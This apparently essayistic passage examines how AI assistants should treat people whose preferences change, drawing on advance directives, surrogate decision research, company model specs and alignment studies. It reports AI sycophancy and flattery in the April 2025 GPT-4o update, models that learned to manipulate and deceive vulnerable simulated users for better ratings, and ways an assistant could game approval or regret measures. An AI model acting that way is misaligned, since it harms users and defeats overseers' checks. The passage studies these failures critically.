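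The weights are a further difficulty. A person could set them, but the thirty-year-old and the seventy-year-old would probably set them differently.

### Binding a later self

When Alice asked her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, she was giving her present self authority over her later self. Medicine has a well-developed version of this called the advance directive, which states the treatments someone would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a valid advance refusal binds doctors as if the patient had made it when the treatment was offered. People can withdraw the refusal while they are still able to decide. It ceases to be valid if they have done something clearly inconsistent with it, and it does not apply if there are good grounds to think that something they did not foresee would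 have changed their mind.

Dementia produces the hardest cases. Suppose someone dreads the condition and refuses life-saving treatment in advance, but later seems content while living with it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that the earlier wishes should prevail because they express the person's view of their life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that doctors should focus on the patient's current interests, which may differ from those of the person who signed the refusal. Dworkin's view is close to initial reward in the earlier table, and Dresser's is close to real-time reward.

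The English rule gives a person's earlier decision authority mainly when they later cannot decide for themselves. By that standard, Alice can cancel her request whenever she likes, since a craving for a burger doesn't remove her capacity to decide. But that makes the request useless, because it only matters on evenings when she wants to cancel it.

A sensible compromise is for Alice and her assistant to agree that she can cancel the rule with a day's notice. A wish that appears only when the burger is close will usually pass by the next day. Similarly, the walker who gave in at the donut store's door would have chosen the café from further away. If Alice has changed her mind, she will still want to cancel the next day, and the rule will have affected only one dinner. The assistant should also make exceptions for situations she didn't foresee, such as being stuck at an airport where nothing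 else is open.

The one-day delay won't help if the assistant has spent the intervening months persuading Alice not to worry about her health, because she would then cancel the rule calmly and sincerely a day in advance.

### Approval after the fact

Kanwal and Tran want an assistant to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, without breaking certain limits on how it may change the person. One of these limits is reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the whole history of the interaction and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at the end. A measure $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if the person, looking back from $\theta_T$, thinks that a readily available alternative would have been better. The assistant may use only plans for which

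$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of regret that somebody has decided to tolerate.

The rule protects the reluctant poet, who would look back on his career with dismay. It also lets an assistant suggest things that feel unpleasant now but the person will later be glad of, such as physiotherapy. But it doesn't settle the two-period case. Looking back, the changed self prefers 18 to 8, and a person left alone prefers 10 to 4. Both would endorse what happened to them, so the rule allows both options.

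A more serious problem is that successful brainwashing passes too, since its victims approve of the result. The formula requires only that the final self approves, not that it is well informed or arose in an acceptable way. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in preferences to be well grounded in fact, to stay within bounds that guard against manipulation, and to leave people with more power over their lives. Reflective endorsement can therefore be only one test among several, and it is better at catching changes that people regret than at justifying ones they approve of.

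Inner coherence, another of Kanwal and Tran's limits, has a similar weakness. They describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants at the bottom, through practical goals and a sense of identity, to lasting values at the top. Under this limit, the assistant should not let the layers conflict too much over time. One measure of conflict they suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of choosing each option under two layers. If Alice would choose fast food 90 per cent of the time when following her short-term wants, but only 10 per cent when following her values, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

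| How the assistant reduces the conflict | Wants choose fast food | Values choose fast food | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| It helps her to enjoy salad | 30% | 10% | 0.05 |
| It persuades her that health hardly matters | 90% | 70% | 0.05 |

The second and third rows get the same credit under the measure. Kanwal and Tran would presumably prefer the second, because they recommend revising practical goals to serve a person's deeper commitments. An assistant would need that preference built in separately. Their proposal is a sketch, and they leave open how to measure the layers in a real person.

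### A simulation of old values and new norms

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated what might happen if everyone had an assistant that stayed loyal to their existing values while society's norms kept changing. Such loyalty might seem safest if assistants shouldn't change people.

They gave each of 1,000 simulated people a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point $V$ in a space with 60 dimensions, the assistant's picture of those values is another point $M$, and the norms that currently work best for that person are a third point, $E$. Ignoring small random changes, the person's values move at each step by

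$$\alpha(M - V) + w_{\text{soc}}(\bar{V} - V) + w_{\text{learn}}(E - V),$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average of their neighbours' values. The assistant meanwhile updates its picture by $\lambda(V - M)$. The parameter $\alpha$ is the anchor, and it sets how strongly the assistant pulls people back towards its picture of them, which is always somewhat out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", but admit that the usage is unusual and that one could also see it as a kind of influence.

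When the norms drifted, stronger anchoring left people further behind them and made them worse off by the model's measure. The reason is clearest in a simplified version with one person, no neighbours and a steady drift. The person's values settle at a fixed distance behind the norms, equal to the distance the norms travel in

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w_{\text{learn}}}$$

steps. With the default learning rate of 0.05 for people, the formula gives these results.

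| Anchoring ($\alpha$) | Speed at which the assistant updates ($\lambda$) | Person's lag behind the norms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.1 (default) | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

The person may not notice the problem. In the simplified version, the assistant's picture of the person stays 10 steps out of date at the default updating speed, however strong the anchor is. People in the model decide whether to use the assistant by how well it matches their own values, so at the default rate of drift they would use it more than 99 per cent of the time, whether they were 20 steps behind the norms or 120. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In another run, after a large jump in the norms, weakly anchored people soon recovered, but strongly anchored people stayed far from the new norms and kept relying on their assistants.

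The lag can also slow social change if institutions adapt to what people currently value. Suppose norms move towards the average person's values at a rate of 0.05 a step, while outside forces such as new technology push them forward. The norms then advance at half the speed of the outside push if assistants exert no pull, at a third of it with the default anchor, and at a seventh with an anchor of 0.5.

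The results follow quite directly from the model's assumptions that there is a best set of norms at every moment and that people do better the closer they are to it. Under those assumptions, resisting change can only do harm. If the norms were drifting towards cruelty, the same anchor would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can sometimes be morally necessary, but the model can't represent such a case. It also contains no data from real users. It does show that an assistant can change how someone's values develop by reminding them of who they were, without promoting a value of its own.

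Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the anchor and updating faster whenever a person falls behind the norms. But a real assistant doesn't know the best norms, so it can't measure how far behind anyone is. And if it instantly adopts each new want, it will also adopt slips and cravings. An assistant could reasonably follow a person's new tastes quickly when mistakes do little harm, as with music, and more slowly when the person's health is at stake.

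### When does advice become manipulation?

Several of these answers depend on distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence. If a person's goals were fixed, an assistant could define advice as whatever helps them reach those goals and manipulation as whatever leads them away. Neither definition works when the person's goals are unsettled.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes (2026) doubts that a precise distinction exists between counsel and manipulation. He argues that people ordinarily draw it by asking where an action began. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we trace the act back to Bob's will. This treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes, but everyone's wants have causes, including their upbringing, their friends and what they had for breakfast.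 The idea of an uncaused will gives an AI system less guidance the better the system can predict how a person will respond to each thing it might say. Byrnes also points out that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. An AI system with an aim of its own could therefore gradually shift people's values while classifying everything it said as helpful advice.

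One reader replied that manipulation can be defined without free will, as giving people false beliefs that lead them to serve the manipulator's goals instead of their own. This definition covers Bob's button and probably most of the worst cases. It also gives an assistant a rule it can follow, which is not to mislead. But an assistant can also steer people with the truth. Suppose someone is torn about taking a job abroad, and there are five good reasons to go and five to stay. An assistant that mentions only the reasons to go has said nothing false, and the person may now have more accurate beliefs. The reader could count this as a misleading partial truth. But the assistant would then have to know which omissions matter, and that depends on what the person cares about, which is still unsettled.

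Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has proposed penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He offers this only as a stopgap, since it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse than Harms admits, because plain facts can also change what people want. Harms answered that his rule concerns only what people want for its own sake. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes their plans but not their values, so the rule allows it. This is a fair reply for facts of that kind, but the rule would still penalise teaching that leads a pupil to love chemistry for its own sake.

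Another baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Influence would count as advice if it moved them towards that conclusion and as manipulation if it moved them away. This would allow the chemistry teacher's influence, but nobody knows what unlimited reflection would lead to, or whether it would reach a stable conclusion. An assistant that relied on its own guess could use it to justify almost any influence on the person.

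Byrnes considers a more modest standard, in which the AI gives relevant information without trying to steer what the person ends up wanting. He rejects it for the work he thinks matters most, explaining difficult truths about AI, because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. This objection seems too strong for everyday help. A surgeon can work hard to make sure a patient understands the risks of an operation without trying to get them to agree to it. Beliefs and wants affect each other, as Byrnes says, but an assistant can still avoid choosing its words to produce a particular decision.

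The remaining replies are about relying on human judgement. One reader accepted that there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence, and suggested that people draw it themselves by telling an AI system to avoid whatever they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. Another objected that a system with its own aim would look for ways to influence the person that they wouldn't recognise as manipulation. The person might have no complaint at the end of a conversation that would have appalled them if someone had described it at the start.

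That objection is a reason to ask for the person's judgement in advance, as Byrnes recommends in a footnote, because a brainwashed person will be happy in hindsight about having been brainwashed. Demski pointed out in a related comment that people usually trust their later opinions more than their present ones, because they expect to have learned something, but not opinions they will hold when drunk or after someone has deceived them. He calls a change legitimate if it is the kind they would trust. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Demski doesn't claim to know what makes a change legitimate, and expects the full answer to be as complicated as human values.

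This test can distinguish the two stories that fit the same numbers. The assistant can ask someone who dislikes exercise, beforehand, whether they would like to become a person who enjoys running. Many would say yes, even if they would hate a run today, but few people would want to become hooked on slot machines, however much they would enjoy them afterwards. The numbers don't capture this difference because they show only how each self rates each outcome, not how either self would rate becoming the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such views only indirectly, and suggest extending reward functions to also rate changes from one reward function to another.

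Asking in advance has limits. As Tomašev and colleagues note, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences change people in ways they can't appreciate beforehand. Someone without children can't fully know what they would care about as a parent, so their answer is partly a guess. How the assistant describes the future self can also shape the answer. It would help to let the person talk to others who have made the change, including some who regret it, and start with a version they can stop.

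Organisations can use the same safeguard. Before hiring a consultant, a board could agree that the consultant may recommend strategies but may not help choose new directors, who would later judge the consultant's work. An ecosystem can't agree to anything in advance, and the goals that change belong to the people who look after it. A manager who wanted to look successful could teach the public to expect fewer fish. That would make a stock seem healthier without adding any fish, as Canada's lower limit did for northern cod. People can guard against this by writing down what they expect of a lake or fishery before the work begins, and by requiring anyone who later changes the standard to report results under the old one too.

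## Checking whether the help helped

A board that wrote down what it expected from a consultant can compare the result with its notes. Most assistants get feedback much sooner, when the person thanks them, clicks a thumbs-up or comes back the next day. This feedback is easy to collect and reveals plain failures, such as a wrong answer or a misunderstood request. But people give it before they have seen the consequences. If their goals conflict, their feedback also reflects whichever goal is foremost in their mind at that moment, and an assistant can improve it by flattering them or agreeing with whatever they are leaning towards.

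### An invented comparison

Suppose 300 people are torn between keeping a secure job and starting a business. A hundred talk to an agreeable assistant, which praises the plan and drafts a resignation letter. Another hundred talk to a questioning assistant, which asks how long their savings would last and suggests requesting unpaid leave first. The remaining hundred decide alone. The figures in this example are made up.

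| Number of people out of 100 | Agreeable assistant | Questioning assistant | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the conversation that evening | 90 | 65 | – |
| Regretted their decision a year later | 45 | 20 | 30 |
| Endorsed the way they had decided, after seeing what else they could have done | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Could still return to their old job | 15 | 70 | 50 |
| Had less in savings than the minimum they set beforehand | 35 | 10 | 20 |
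| Had lost badly on either security or independence | 60 | 30 | 40 |

The agreeable assistant gets much higher ratings that evening, but a year later the questioning one is ahead. The last column, for people with no assistant, is just as important, because without it we could tell which assistant did better but not whether either helped. On every later test, the agreeable assistant left people worse off than having no assistant.

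Later regret can be a sign of bad help, as when people wish they had never sent a resignation letter. But regret depends partly on luck, since a recession can ruin a sound plan, and people who never find out that they had a better option won't feel it. Regret as decision theorists define it would include those people. An assistant could also keep regret low by not mentioning alternatives, or by recommending whatever the person was already doing, so that they would have little to blame on the assistant.

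Reflective endorsement, the person's approval after informed reflection, is less sensitive to luck because people judge how they decided. It also credits the assistant for questions that were unwelcome at the time. Its main weakness is that an assistant can pass the test by changing the person who judges, as brainwashing does, or by choosing which alternatives the person sees when they look back. Somebody else should therefore prepare the list of alternatives, preferably from notes the person made before the help began.

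Follow-up surveys can also mislead if unhappy people don't answer. Suppose half of the users who endorse their decision reply, but only a tenth of the rest do. The agreeable assistant's 100 users then send 26 replies, 20 of them favourable, so its endorsement rate appears to be 77 per cent instead of 40. Whoever runs the survey has to follow up with the people who have stopped using the assistant.

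The other three tests rely less on what people report. Counting the options someone still has will reveal those they have closed off, even if they are too proud to mention them. But it penalises a founder who gladly gave up the old job for good, and an assistant could score well by discouraging every commitment or adding options that nobody wants.

A bank statement can show whether someone's savings fell below the minimum they set. Checking each person's savings this way catches disasters that an average would hide, but an assistant could pass the check by doing nothing, or by leaving everyone one pound above their minimum. An assistant could also talk people into lowering their minimum if they hadn't written it down beforehand.

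Checking each goal, department or species separately shows whether helping some of them harmed another. Ecologists do much the same when they monitor several species in a lake. The check misses any part that nobody listed, such as a founder's wish to see more of their children. When goals conflict, some loss may be unavoidable, so a loss is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that the help was bad. An assistant that wanted to hide losses could favour the parts most likely to complain.

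Using several measures makes cheating easier to catch, because an assistant that cheats on one will usually do badly on another. Flattery raises approval but pushes more people below their savings limit. Blocking every commitment preserves options but leaves people without the independence they wanted. This protection weakens if developers train the assistant on all the measures, so they should keep some out of training and use them only for checking.

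### How well do relatives know a patient's wishes?

If a patient never regains the ability to decide, nobody can ask them later whether their treatment was what they wanted. Doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a close relative, what the patient would have wanted. Researchers have measured how accurate these guesses are, and the results give a human standard for assistants that have to guess.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 studies. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The review covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making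 is inadequate*, and surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

Even this figure may overstate how well surrogates know the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports how 200 pairs answered four questions about treatment after a stroke. The right-hand column, calculated from those answers, shows how often someone would have been right by assuming that every patient wanted the more popular option.

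| Choice | Surrogate was right | More popular option was right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

Only five patients would have refused the drug when the alternative was no treatment, and surrogates identified just one of them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) claims that surrogates in general are no more reliable than chance. This is close to the truth for these stroke decisions if chance means knowing only what most patients choose, but it is hard to reconcile with 68 per cent accuracy on mostly yes-or-no questions if chance means tossing a coin.

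The systematic review found that discussing a patient's wishes beforehand did not significantly improve surrogates' accuracy. Two small studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* are more encouraging. In one study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. In another, of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a member of the study team. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) suggests that discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* similarly found that earlier conversations gave surrogates confidence in their decisions, although they could not entirely put their own wishes aside. An assistant with a long memory of someone's conversations might also become more likely to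 answer without becoming more accurate.

Patients' wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A surrogate who remembers an old conversation perfectly will therefore sometimes be wrong. Even when patients state their current wishes, their care orders may not match. In one study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026), the care orders in medical records agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time.

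### Software that predicts for patients

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that researchers would survey large numbers of people about imagined treatments. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what a similar patient would want. Rid and Wendler thought it could predict an average person's preferences at least as accurately as surrogates do. The stroke figures suggest that surrogates' accuracy is easy to match, and that a predictor could match it while failing nearly everyone with an unusual wish.

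A newer proposal would adapt a language model to the patient's own digital footprint. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) argues for personalising predictions. Often no treatment is medically superior, so the choice depends on how this particular patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a model is unnecessary if the patient's messages contain good evidence of what they wanted, because people can read the messages directly and see the context. Without that evidence, the model's answer will sound plausible but at best reflect what similar people want.

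The second half of the objection is stronger, because a fluent answer in the patient's own style could persuade a grieving family that there was evidence when there was none. The first half doesn't account for how long it would take to read ten years of messages at a bedside. Software that found the relevant passages would save that time and still leave the judgement to people.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) reviews the reasons for and against these tools, but no accuracy test of a personalised predictor seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Even a good test would have to use imagined scenarios, since nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated.

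### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, publish documents on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released its current one in January 2026. It replaced a 2023 list of principles drawn partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026).

*Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to consider what a person wants from the exchange, the goal behind it, any standards they haven't mentioned, their right to make their own decisions and their long-term wellbeing. For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way.

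Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and to encourage reliance only when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but that changes if they have said they want to improve. Claude therefore has to predict what the person would endorse on reflection, usually without hearing what they think a year later. Anthropic gives no formula for weighing wellbeing against autonomy, and admits that it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users.

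When instructions from different principals conflict, Claude should usually trust Anthropic most, then the business that has built a product with Claude, then the user. The order isn't strict, and businesses cannot override some user protections.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the company's goals as empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. In a March 2026 account of its approach, OpenAI describes a chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source and guides the model when they conflict or leave something out. The company also commits to benefiting users, rather than pursuing revenue or keeping people on the product when that does them no good.

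*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists rules from the spec's February 2025 version, such as avoiding sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises in a user's request, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

These documents show what the companies intend. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. OpenAI has released tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec, but a model could follow every rule without leaving its users better off.

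### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows what can happen when immediate approval gets too much weight. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

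OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

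OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision, and now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence comes from people's impressions and the user ratings look good.

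OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that a single default personality could not suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

This account comes from the company itself, which describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It does show that a model can be popular in a short trial and still be withdrawn by its developer within days.

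### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain of Anthropic, with co-authors from the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looked for harms that approval might not reveal. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

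A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. In one pattern, people asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and to decide how many hours to wait before replying. This creates a potential for harm even when the messages match what the person feels.

The sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate.

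Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common serious problem, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Potential harm of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so.

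Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| At least moderate potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements or acted against their own values | Well below average |

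Users' immediate approval therefore didn't show the potential for harm, and their regret showed only some of the actual harm. People who sent messages that Claude had written sometimes regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, and someone who thinks an assistant has exposed a plot against them has reason to feel grateful rather than regretful.

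The ratings are limited evidence because only some users leave them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may like to defer. The share of rated conversations with potential harm rose during the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users or in who chose to leave ratings.

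They also tested a preference model, which scores responses during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Claude produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not much change the rate of disempowering replies. So the model's scores did not favour such replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but they did little to reduce them.

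Outsiders can apply the study's published prompts to other assistants, but they can't read the conversations to check the results. The definition is also hard to apply to people whose goals are unsettled. Someone torn about a relationship may feel that a break-up message is entirely their own when they send it in the evening, then disown it the next morning.

### Experiments with simulated users

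Researchers outside the companies have tested the effects of training on approval more directly. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users in practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

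This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of conversations involve vulnerable users, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none. Developers therefore need to check vulnerable groups separately, as an assistant to a company should check each department. Unlike the GPT-4o episode, the experiment isolates the effect of feedback, though it is from 2024 and its simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones.

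An assistant can also fail over months of use by continuing to serve goals the person has given up. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests for this with conversations generated by a program. The program creates a user with linked preferences, then makes life events change some of them. Later conversations mention the events without stating the new preferences, though these may show up in what the user says afterwards. Because the program made the changes, researchers know the user's current preference and what caused it, which they can't learn from ordinary chat records.

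Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that they love long runs, then mentions a knee operation in March. If the assistant suggests a half-marathon in May, it may have failed to find the March conversation, or found it without realising what it implied. To tell these failures apart, *HorizonBench* includes a version with a short history and others that vary how explicitly the user expresses preferences. If the assistant still suggests the half-marathon when the user mentioned the operation only a few messages ago, a longer memory won't fix the problem.

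*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) also uses long generated conversations. Many models failed to bring up and follow a user's known preferences in open-ended replies, the task closest to ordinary use. Even capable models got significantly worse as the conversation grew longer and the user expressed preferences less directly. Models also had difficulty applying a known preference to an unfamiliar situation.

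Both tests compare the assistant's answer with a preference the program assigned to the user. A real runner may still want to run the half-marathon after the operation and also want to protect the knee. An assistant might help that runner by suggesting a gentler race and asking what the doctor had said, but comparing its answer with a single stored preference could not show whether it had helped.
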